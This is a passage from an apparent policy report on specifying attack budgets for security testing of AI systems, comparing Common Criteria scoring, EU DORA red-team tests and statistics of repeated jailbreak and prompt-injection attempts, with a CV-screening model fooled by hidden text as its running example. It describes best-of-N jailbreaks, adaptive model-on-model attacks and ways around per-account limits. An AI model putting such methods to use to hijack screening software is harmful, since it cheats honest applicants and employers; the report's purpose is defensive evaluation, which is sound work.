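- Significant risk, such as an automated checkout. An attacker might put a sticker on an expensive item so that the machine takes it for a cheap one. The laboratory concentrates on physical attacks that have worked in the real world, and spends little time on attacks that alter only the digital image.
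- High risk, such as a self-driving car. The laboratory assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the model and its defences. It looks for methods that can break the same or similar defences and makes promising digital attacks work under real lighting and camera angles.

The high-risk example comes close to an adaptive attacker. But the table is mainly for choosing among published attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found that each defence needs an attack tuned to it. A laboratory that ran only the published attacks left after filtering would still be testing against a fixed set.

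A different weakness of the low-risk example is its assumption that an unskilled attacker can't use a sophisticated attack. Someone else may have built the attack and given it away. The Common Criteria already state that freely distributed tools may need little expertise. A laboratory should therefore score a published attack by the effort needed to use it rather than to invent it.

The project was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026). The same working group's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) asked experts for more attack scenarios, set 12 June as the deadline for an updated draft and allowed comments until 31 July. The draft must then go through a committee stage, an enquiry and final approval.

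In the abstract for *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk planned for 1 October 2026 at ICCC, the annual Common Criteria conference, one of the editors promised attention to language models and agents as well. The editor also said later projects might try out the scoring on a model product, so nobody seems to have validated it yet.

### A protection profile for AI

A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one category of product, so that a developer writing its own security target can't leave out the difficult parts. Another talk planned for the same day, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), was to present a profile for machine learning systems in general. The profile takes its list of AI-specific assets from the draft standard prEN 18282.

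The presenters propose conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing aimed at the AI-specific assets, which they contrast with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model itself. Existing laboratories could start this testing quickly, and it would find weaknesses such as an unprotected store of training data. Whether it would find a hidden instruction in a CV depends on whether the correct rating counts as an asset and whether the testers know how to attack a language model.

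The working group is also writing ISO/IEC 26160, which will contain ISO's notes on applying the Common Criteria to AI. A separate study examines whether AI fits the standard's concept of a product, which assumes installation on the customer's premises.

### Does the scoring work for AI?

Almost every current language model would fail under the general table. The universal jailbreak that took the UK institute's experts over seven hours would score only 7 points: 6 for expertise, 1 for easy access, and none for taking less than a day, using public knowledge or using standard equipment. That total is too low for any certificate. The institute's 10-minute jailbreak would score at most the same, so the table would not show the difference between the two. The smart-card table does distinguish an hour from a day, but a table for AI would need finer steps at the bottom of the scale, where nearly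 all the attacks are.

Points for inside knowledge cause the opposite problem. Suppose an expert who knows exactly how a filter works can break it in less than a day. If the design is public, the attack scores 6 and the product fails. If only a few insiders know the design, the same attack scores 17 and the product could earn a "high" certificate. But Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON usually succeeded even without knowledge of the defence. Secrecy should therefore earn far fewer points in AI than the general table gives it, and a laboratory should also try the attack without knowing the design.

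Reducing the attacker's effort to a single total may be a mistake. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk in machine learning that its developers tried out on autonomous vehicles, finds that no single value could represent this effort and reports four values separately. A certificate needs a pass mark, so it is hard to avoid combining the values, but the laboratory could also publish them separately.

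The factors proposed for ISO/IEC 25959 don't include attack success rate. This matters less for smart cards, because an attacker needs to extract the key only once. An attack on a language model may work once in 30 attempts, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do. Evaluators may adjust a rating when an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, but the basic method has no rule for how much.

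Attacks on smart cards and on CV readers differ most in how hard they are to repeat after the first success. ENISA's document sorts attacks on smart cards into nine broad types, and repeating many of them takes laboratory equipment and cards that the attacker may destroy. Copying a text that fools a CV reader takes no effort, so exploitation would add almost nothing to the attack's score. Almost all the effort would go into finding the text, and much of that work may already be done, since attackers can draw on thousands of papers. Limits on the number of queries, which helped so much in the PIN example, slow down whoever develops a template but not the applicants who copy it.

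These are reasons to rewrite the table rather than abandon the method. A laboratory that scores attacks has to state what the attacker knew, how long the attack took and what equipment it needed, but Article 15 does not require this information.

### Laboratories that developers pay

The developer normally chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. The scoring leaves room for leniency because a few points for expertise or access can change the result.

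The EUCC's main safeguard is that the certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and checks that it applied the method correctly. For "high" certificates, the national authority must also authorise the laboratory, after interviewing its staff and reviewing at least one pilot evaluation. At least every five years, experts from certification bodies in at least two other member states assess each certification body that issues "high" certificates. National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates a year, which they must choose by risk. If they chose at random, that minimum would reach fewer than one in five certificates during a five-year life.

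The safeguards are weaker after the certificate is issued. When threats change, the laboratory that first tested the product re-assesses it, which saves time but means it must look for faults in its own earlier work. The laboratory also helps with the extra review when an authority selects a product it tested. If a laboratory breaks the rules, however, the national authority can have a different one repeat the tests.

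## Simulated attacks on EU financial firms

The EU already requires large banks, insurers and other important financial firms to undergo an adaptive attack, in which a team of testers tries to break into a firm's systems without theknowledge of the staff who defend them. The requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing. A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses, and "threat-led" means that it imitates attackers who pose a real threat to the firm.

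Supervisors originally relied mainly on checking whether banks complied with rules. Attacks such as the one by North Korean hackers on Bangladesh Bank in 2016 showed that they also needed to test what a bank could withstand, according to *TIBER-EU*, an introduction by the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and the Bundesbank). The European Central Bank (ECB) published a common method, also called TIBER-EU, in 2018, and lawmakers later required DORA's technical standards to follow it. Those standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), are binding. The current version of the method, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), gives detailed guidance on how to meet them.

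### Selection and scope

A public authority decides which firms must take part. The standards cover the most systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, the institutions that hold securities centrally or guarantee trades, and payment companies that handled over €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm if a test isn't justified, and it can add firms of other kinds.

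Once the authority notifies a firm, the firm has three months to submit a plan and six months to define the scope. It sets up a small control team to manage the test, and only this team and the firm's management should know about the test within the firm. The firm lists all its critical functions, such as payments, and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. The management body and then the authority must approve the list, so the firm can't exclude its weakest system without their approval.

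The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to every test. They approve the main documents, receive weekly progress reports during the attack and can object to the firm's choice of testers.

### Scenarios from real attackers

An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and what those attackers could find, such as stolen passwords, revealing posts by employees and web addresses that customers could mistake for the firm's own. This typically takes about four weeks. The provider then proposes scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three, which must include interrupted service, corrupted data and leaked confidential information.

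In an invented example, a criminal group tricks a bank employee, moves through the internal network and reaches the system that releases large transfers. Testers would call access to that system a "flag", meaning a target they try to reach.

This produces a more independent threat model than the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which a model's developer also writes the risk scenarios. A financial firm still has some influence because it pays the intelligence provider and chooses among the proposals, but the authority must approve the resulting report.

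At most one of the selected scenarios may be based on a possible future threat rather than a known one. This keeps the tests realistic but favours attacks that criminals already use. An attack on a bank's AI model that only researchers have demonstrated could probably be included only as that one scenario, and only if no other future threat was chosen.

### Twelve weeks of attack

The testers, or "red team", attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The firm's defenders are not told about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. If an employee notices the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test managers must approve it.

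The red team's plan describes the expected route to each flag, but the ECB states that the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook". If one route fails, the testers should find another, as a capable attacker would. The binding standards are less explicit about this, but they require a plan written for the particular firm and a report on the attack routes that failed as well as those that worked. A team that only replayed a fixed set of old attacks would therefore struggle to comply.

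Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, so the control team can give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. The testers can then examine what lies behind an outer defence they couldn't breach. Kurakin and colleagues similarly switched off Google's outer defences to attack the Gemini model directly. The firm must report every leg-up, so the authority can tell which flags the testers reached without help.

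Twelve weeks is a clearer measure of attack effort than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act, but it counts only calendar time. The smallest external team allowed has three people, who would spend 36 person-weeks on the attack if they all worked full time. That is nearly three times what ENISA expects for testing a new smart-card chip at the highest level. But the standards don't require full-time work, and three scenarios run one after another would get only four weeks each.

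The minimum is also the same whatever tools the testers use, including AI agents. The ECB has asked banks for an action plan against attackers who use AI, due by 31 October 2026, according to KPMG's *ECB calls for an action plan against AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

### The review and the repair plan

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders, or "blue team", about it. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The blue team then compares that report with its own records and lists the steps it detected. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams replay it together. They also hold a joint "purple teaming" exercise, in which they can explore routes the red team had no time to try.

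The firm then writes a summary and a repair plan, which are due eight weeks after the authority confirms that the two teams' reports are complete. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed remedy, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

After a test, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the firm carried it out according to the rules. The attestation gives the dates, the functions covered, the length of the attack in days and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. The ECB says that a test doesn't end in a "pass or fail", and the attestation doesn't have to include whether the red team reached any flags. Banks could therefore receive almost identical attestations whether their testers reached every flag or none. Theattestation's main use is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of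 demanding their own.

A firm can still be refused an attestation for running the test badly. Under TIBER-EU, a test manager may invalidate a test because of foul play, poor quality or a breach of secrecy. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can also end a test at a large bank it supervises and require the bank to repeat it.

A good argument for this arrangement is that a pass mark would give firms a reason to choose easy scenarios and weak testers. A firm that only has to repair what the testers find has less to lose from a thorough attack, though some risk remains because the ECB's supervisors assess the results and the repair plan. The standards encourage authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during a test, but this only partly helps because the supervisors still receive the findings afterwards.

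Firms may also approach the tests differently now that they are mandatory, since under TIBER-EU they were voluntary in most countries. Richter and Wellischowitsch (2025), in *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, an article published by the Austrian central bank, warn that the tests could now become a formality without real benefit.

Another weakness is that the authority can issue the attestation once the repair plan is ready, even if the repairs aren't finished. The standards don't require the red team to attack the repaired systems. The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 left a similar gap, since it didn't cover the final safeguards.

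### Rules for the testers

Article 27 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*, calls for testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". The technical standards set conditions for this that an authority can check. An external testing company needs at least five references from earlier assignments. Its team must have a manager with five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each, and together they must have taken part in five previous assignments. The company also needs insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, which is important because its testers attack a bank's live systems.

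The firm must send the authority evidence of all this before it signs a contract. In exceptional circumstances it may hire testers who don't meet the requirements, provided that it takes measures against the added risk and records them. The attestation is apparently meant to disclose when this happens, but the annex that lists the attestation's contents refers to Article 5(3) of the standards, and Article 5 has only two paragraphs. TIBER-EU avoids the problem by having the attestation state whether the testers and the intelligence provider met TIBER-EU's requirements.

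Banks under the ECB's direct supervision must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own employees if the authority approves. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the previous 12 months. Every third test requires an external team, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. At the usual pace of one test every three years, a firm could go nine years between fully external tests.

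Another problem with internal testers, according to the ECB, is that they already know what the firm can detect, so they imitate an outside criminal less realistically. The same knowledge would be useful in testing an AI system against adaptive attackers, but the provider could give it to outside testers by sharing its documentation.

### Frequency, cost and findings

Article 26, whose text appears in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years. The authority can ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risks and circumstances. The article doesn't list events, such as a major software change, that automatically require a new test. For banks the ECB supervises, a voluntary test doesn't postpone the next compulsory one.

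The ECB attributes the three-year norm to the resources and costs involved. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, calls the tests "very resource-intensive" in its *DORA*, and the regulation's preamble says that only a small percentage of financial firms should bear the expense. None of these sources gives a figure, but the timetable gives some idea of the effort. A test with the minimum 12 weeks of attack takes about 14 months if the firm uses all the time allowed for preparation and review, not counting the time the authority needs to assess the reports. The supplier of a language model may release several new versions in that time.

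Findings are sensitive because a detailed report would help a real attacker. The people involved use code names for the tests, and neither Article 26 nor the technical standards require anyone to publish the results. Under TIBER-EU, authorities analyse the findings from all their tests and share common weaknesses in a form that lets other firms learn from them without revealing which firms were tested.

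Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that a much broader ECB review found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of banks. This suggests that a large part of the industry would miss a strict pass mark for cybersecurity in general. But the figure comes from the ECB's regular supervision, so it doesn't show how often red teams reach their flags.

### What carries over to AI

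The most useful idea for AI is probably to test people and technology together in secret. A DORA-style test would include the access controls and monitoring that GovAI found neglected in current evaluations. It would show whether a company notices a series of jailbreak attempts, how quickly it closes the account and whether the attacker can open another.

A repair plan also suits weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove, such as prompt injection. A product with such a weakness could lose its certificate under the EUCC, but under a DORA-style system the maker of the CV reader could keep selling it while limiting the damage, for instance by having a recruiter check every shortlisted candidate. The employer would learn little from the attestation, though, because it wouldn't record how easily applicants had fooled the software.

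Under DORA, a bank must normally ensure that the IT suppliers included in a test take part. If a supplier's participation could harm its other customers, several financial firms can join in one "pooled" test, for which the supplier hires the external testers and one of the firms directs the work. Makers of recruitment software that rent the same language model could also test it jointly. This would strengthen their bargaining position and spare the model's developer dozens of separate tests, but each maker would still have to test its own filters and prompts.

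Other parts of the method exist because nobody can make a full copy of a bank. Testers have to attack the live systems, carefully, and each scenario usually gives them one result. The maker of a CV reader can attack a copy of its software thousands of times without affecting a real applicant, so it can measure an attack success rate, which a DORA test doesn't provide.

The number of companies is a bigger obstacle. In Luxembourg, a major financial centre, about fifteen institutions were due for such tests under a programme that began in 2022, according to InCyber's *Hacking TIBER a trial and error framework*. DNB and Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* points out that firms also need a base level of security before a test is worthwhile. High-risk AI systems come from companies of every size, many of which could not afford three experienced testers for 12 weeks.

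Financial firms also have supervisors who know their business and can assign a test manager and an alternate to each test. No authority has that role for recruitment software. The Commission does supervise the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and there are few enough of these developers for such tests to be practical. But the Commission's small evaluation unit would need test managers who understand attacks on AI.

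## How much attack effort a test should specify

EU law requires a simulated attack on a large bank to last at least 12 weeks, but it sets no minimum effort for attacks that test an AI system that reads CVs. The table compares how the laws, standards and testing programmes define the attack budget and a passing result.

| Case | Unit of effort | Amount | Attacker's knowledge | Result needed to pass |
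|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | None | None | Not specified | An "appropriate level" of cybersecurity |
| Draft standard prEN 18282 | None in the public headings | None in the public headings | Has its own section | Has its own section, less than a page long |
| Re-attack of twelve defences | Mainly queries | Up to 800 per case in the search attack | Up to full knowledge of the defence | None |
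| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Working days | 20 as a guide, for the whole evaluation | At least the skills of the misusers in the provider's scenario | The provider's own risk tiers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert hours | No fixed amount; the institute measures the time to a universal jailbreak | Expert knowledge of jailbreaks | None |
| US agent-hijacking experiment | Repeats of each attack | 1 or 25; development time unknown | Attacks developed on the target model | None |
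| Common Criteria | Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | 10, 14, 20 or 25, depending on the level | Anything from public to insider knowledge, which earns points | No working attack below the claimed level |
| Draft scoring table for image recognition | The same points, with queries and computing time | Not yet settled | From very little to everything, depending on the risk | Presumably the same |
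| DORA tests of financial firms | Weeks | At least 12 | What outsiders can find out, plus any "leg-up" | None, but the firm must write a repair plan |

Only the Common Criteria tie a definite amount of effort to a pass mark, and their attack potential measures what a successful attack required, not how hard the laboratory had to look for one. The Code of Practice describes an attacker with €1 million, but only for the theft of model weights. Most of these units also can't be converted into one another. For example, a program can make 800 queries in an afternoon, so a 12-week limit doesn't imply any particular number of queries.

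Attempts are the easiest unit to reason about, because simple probability links their number to the chance of success.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt on a target succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. A provider could therefore be right that its product stops 99% of attacks, and a critic could also be right that any persistent attacker gets in.

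Testers usually face the reverse problem of deciding what to conclude when every attempt has failed. After n failures, the highest chance p of a single attempt succeeding that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n. After 300 failures, p is very probably below 1%. Other methods give slightly different limits. In one scenario in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 60 attacks. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5%, while the researchers' two-sided Wilson interval gives 6%.

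A test in which all n attempts fail can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester will get in. If p, the chance of success per attempt, is 3/n, an attacker who makes n attempts will succeed 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 10% chance against a given target, the tester needs about 28 × k attempts without a success. The tester would need about 280 attempts to cover an applicant who can try ten versions of a CV, and 280,000 to cover a template writer who can try 10,000.

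Both formulas apply only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. A different method has a different p, and the tester can't learn anything about it from failed attempts with last year's templates, however many there were.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. If the attack text never changes and the software always gives the same response to it, 1,000 attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

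Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a success. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers, then after 100 attempts on each target it will count about 63% of targets as broken, even if no attack worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models. One method's success rate was 96% when every answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only put the request back into English.

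In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model that had refused each one when asked once. After 100 repeats of each request, the stricter judge counted at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and the lenient judge for all 50. Some of those answers were incoherent or off the subject, so even the lower figure may be too high. Still, the result shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

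### Why averages mislead

The formula assumes that all targets are equally hard to attack, which is rarely true. Suppose 10% of targets have p = 0.3 and the other 90% have p = 0.001. The average is 3.1%, and anyone who puts that average into the formula gets badly wrong answers:

| Attempts per target | Predicted from the average | Targets actually broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 11% |
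| 100 | 96% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% |

The attacker breaks the easy targets almost at once, then makes slow progress on the hard ones. By 1,000 attempts the attacker has broken two thirds of the targets, but a tester who compared only 10 attempts with 100 might think the success rate was levelling off at about a fifth.

In practice, repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate by less than they would if all targets were equally hard. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong prompt injection succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If all targets had been equally hard, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

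Testers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a target that survived the test as unbreakable. In the example above, suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each target and estimates each target's risk separately. Targets that have not yet fallen would appear to have p = 0, so the tester would predict that 19% of all targets fall within 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 67%.

Averaging over different kinds of attack also hides weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers when several types of alteration are possible. An attacker will choose the type that works best.

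### What happens as attackers keep trying

The "best-of-N" method, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, is about the simplest way to use many attempts. A program makes random, superficial changes to a request, sends up to N versions and keeps the first that works. It does not use failed attempts to choose later ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the method to 159 harmful requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). Within 1,000 attempts per request, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 89% or 93% of them, depending on which judge assessed the responses.

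Their main aim was to predict such figures from a smaller test. They assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then proportional to N^(−α), where the tester estimates α from the results. If half the requests have been broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share is multiplied by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, by the thousandth attempt, so about 80% of requests will have been broken by then.

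Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the target-by-target calculation. A small company could therefore estimate the effect of a large attack budget for a tenth of the cost. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse than a specially trained attack program on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. By the thousandth, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the program, so a tester who compared the two on a single attempt would have chosen the weaker attack for a longer test.

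How far such predictions hold is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N results don't follow a clean power law, and suggests this is partly because these experiments use small sets of requests. A regulator could reasonably accept an extrapolation from 100 attempts to 1,000, but hardly one from 100 to a million.

A statistical model that assumes independent attempts does not fit an adaptive attacker, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. A benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 measures this directly. In 945 contests, three leading models attacked one another in up to 15 rounds. Attacks almost never succeeded in the first round. By the fifteenth, attackers had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.8%, and success rates were still rising when the test stopped.

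In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, attackers who had 15 attempts and could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones won none. A budget of "15 attempts" can therefore describe very different tests, depending on whether attackers can learn from earlier attempts.

With the same number of rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, about three times GPT-5.4's 5.4%. The difference may be partly because models sometimes refuse to write attacks. Using all three attackers produced about twice as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone, but took three times as many contests.

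The defender's memory matters too. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. A model that reads CVs normally starts afresh with each document, so it lacks this advantage.

The best-known figures for effort measured in hours come from Anthropic's contests to break its classifiers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. If each hour counts as one attempt, the 3/n rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025. In that contest, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The revised filters refused fewer harmless requests, so the two contests are not strictly comparable, but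 the second result is consistent with the limit calculated from the first.

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* those for two later models:

| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
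| The same with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code in a restricted setting | 0% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% at 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, the same test | 2.0% at 15 attempts |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it includes. Reporting each test separately is good practice. The first three rows show that a company building on a model can't rely on a single score, because the same model could be almost impossible to hijack in one product and easy to hijack in another. None of the settings resembles a CV reader, where the attacker wants a better rating and the model has no harmful action to recognise.

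### What the budget has to state

A test's attack budget has to specify the number of attempts and the attacker's hours, computing power and knowledge. It also has to specify which people or models carry out the attack, whether the limits apply to each target or to the whole test, what the attacker sees after each attempt, whether they can use it to improve the next one, and how the tester confirms a success.

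The remaining choice is the attack's target. For an attack on one person's account, the target is the account. For an attack on recruitment software, it could be a single CV or the whole hiring process, which would need different tests.

### A specification for the CV reader

A requirement of at most two successes among 200 unsuitable CVs, with up to 500 versions of each, could fail perfectly resistant software because language models vary in their answers. If the software shortlists an unsuitable CV in 0.5% of readings without any trick, about 92% of the candidates would reach the shortlist at least once in 500 readings. The tester can avoid this by having the software read each version three times and counting a success only if the version is shortlisted at least twice. Luck alone would produce that result for about one version in 13,000.

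The requirement also mixes up two attackers. An applicant who acts alone can't see the rating, so 500 attempts are far too many. For someone who writes a template for thousands of others, 500 may be too few. A better specification would test them separately. All the numbers in this one are invented:

| Element | One applicant | A shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | An undeserved place on the shortlist | A text that gets almost any applicant shortlisted |
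| Knowledge | Public advice on beating AI screening | The product's full documentation, including its defences |
| Access | None; the attacker never sees a rating | An account that shows every rating, so the attacker can learn from failures |
| Budget | Ten versions of each CV | Two experienced people and one attack program, each with 40 hours and 20,000 readings |
| Targets | 200 unsuitable CVs | 100 unsuitable CVs for developing templates and 200 new ones for the final measurement |
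| Success | At least one version reaches the shortlist in two of three readings | The CV reaches the shortlist in two of three readings with the template unchanged |
| Pass mark | No more than two of the 200 candidates succeed | Each attacker submits five templates, and none of the 15 works for more than two of the 200 CVs |

An outside tester would run both tests, and the result would be valid for one year or until the provider changed the model. With its defences on, the software would also have to shortlist at least 95% of the suitable candidates it shortlists with them off. The provider would publish the attack budget and the results, including the attack success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 readings.

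The two tests need about 76,000 readings, including a check on honest candidates. At an assumed two cents each, the readings would cost roughly €1,500. The two people would cost another €12,000 at €150 an hour. A small company would notice the expense, but it is far less than the cost of a 12-week attack on a bank.

The pass mark means different things in the two columns. If two of 200 candidates succeed, the true share is below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. That is a low risk when applicants each invent their own trick. But if 5,000 people use the same template and it works for 3.1% of them, 155 undeserving candidates reach a shortlist. At least one success is then practically certain, so the useful measure is the expected number of successes, which is the number of users multiplied by the template's success rate.

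Successes with a shared template also cluster in time. If 5,000 applicants each wrote their own text, the provider would see a small, steady number of failures, whereas a template that works will work for many people in the same week, until the provider notices and blocks it. Jain and colleagues replayed recorded attacks to test whether they still worked. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A template refined on one recruitment product would therefore threaten that product most, along with any rival built on a weaker model.

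*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure of reliability that counts an attack only if it succeeds on all k repeats. This helps find the most dependable attacks, but it would be too generous to the maker of a CV reader. A template that works half the time has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, yet it would put half its users on the shortlist.

### Whether fixed numbers are worth having

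A provider required to make 20,000 attack attempts could make them all weak, and a provider that knows the exact test could tune its product to pass it.

China's rules for generative AI show the risk. The country's basic security requirements, published as a technical document in 2024 and as the national standard GB/T 45654 in 2025, require the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. People check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

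The limit on refusing harmless questions is sensible, and few of the Western regimes have a similar one. But the provider writes its own question bank and can train the model on it. The questions also don't change in response to the answers, so the pass mark measures average behaviour. If a model that just passes gives a forbidden answer to 5% of rewordings, someone who tries 100 of them will succeed more than 99% of the time.

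The Chinese example is a good argument against fixing the questions, but a weaker one against fixing the effort. A standard could deter feeble attempts by requiring a positive control, as medical laboratories do when they check a test on a sample known to be infected. The testers would have to beat a reference product with known weaknesses before attacking the CV reader. If they failed, their results wouldn't count. This check would have exposed the weaker attackers whose failures made Gemini 4 Argon look nearly immune in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

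Numbers also go out of date as attackers' tools improve, some faster than others. A budget in euros partly adjusts itself, because the same money buys a stronger attack every year. The standards body could also require an attacking model from the past six months without naming one, and change the reference product once a year. The number of attempts could then stay the same for longer.

A required minimum attack effort is better than letting each provider set its own budget, even if some providers game the minimum. This holds only if providers have to publish what they did.

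### Whether any system would pass

Another objection is that a demanding test would amount to banning the product, because neither the UK institute nor Kurakin and colleagues found any system that withstood their attacks.

The newest results make this less certain for prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios in its system card, according to The Decoder. By the 3/n rule, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Even so, a pass mark of 1% or 2% at a stated budget is no longer absurd. It is less clear whether a CV reader could meet that mark, since such a system has to let the applicant's text influence the rating.

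If no CV reader could pass the test, that might be a reason to change the product instead. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that a provider shouldn't put a system into use if even state-of-the-art measures can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. He also notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harm to fundamental rights, so someone still has to decide how many displaced applicants are acceptable.

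*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives advice for products that can't be made fully resistant. Its author, David C, a technical director at the centre, uses a CV with hidden text as his example of prompt injection. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

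Much of his advice would work for recruitment software. Ordinary code can discard text that a human reader wouldn't see, which stops hidden lines but not visible flattery. A model that reads strangers' documents should have no more privileges than those strangers, so it shouldn't be able to send email or open other candidates' files. The provider should also log failed attempts, because attackers usually need many tries to refine an attack. For example, an account that uploads the same CV 300 times with small changes probably belongs to a template writer.

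Limiting the number of attempts per account can help a great deal. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of producing a working template, 20,000 attempts give the attacker an 86% chance of success, while 200 give 2%. But the attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, or by refining the template on another model and hoping it also works on the target.

A test could give the provider credit for these measures by counting undeserved interviews instead of undeserved ratings. If a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV and spots nine out of ten undeserving candidates, 155 undeserved places lead to about 16 undeserved interviews. The tester would have to measure how many the recruiter spots, because recruiters who see a high rating may read less critically.

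Even a recruiter who spotted every impostor would repair only part of the damage. If three of the 20 people on a shortlist are impostors, they have displaced three honest candidates, whose CVs the recruiter never sees. The software would have to replace each rejected impostor with the next-ranked candidate, which is easy to program and test.

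## Who should do the testing

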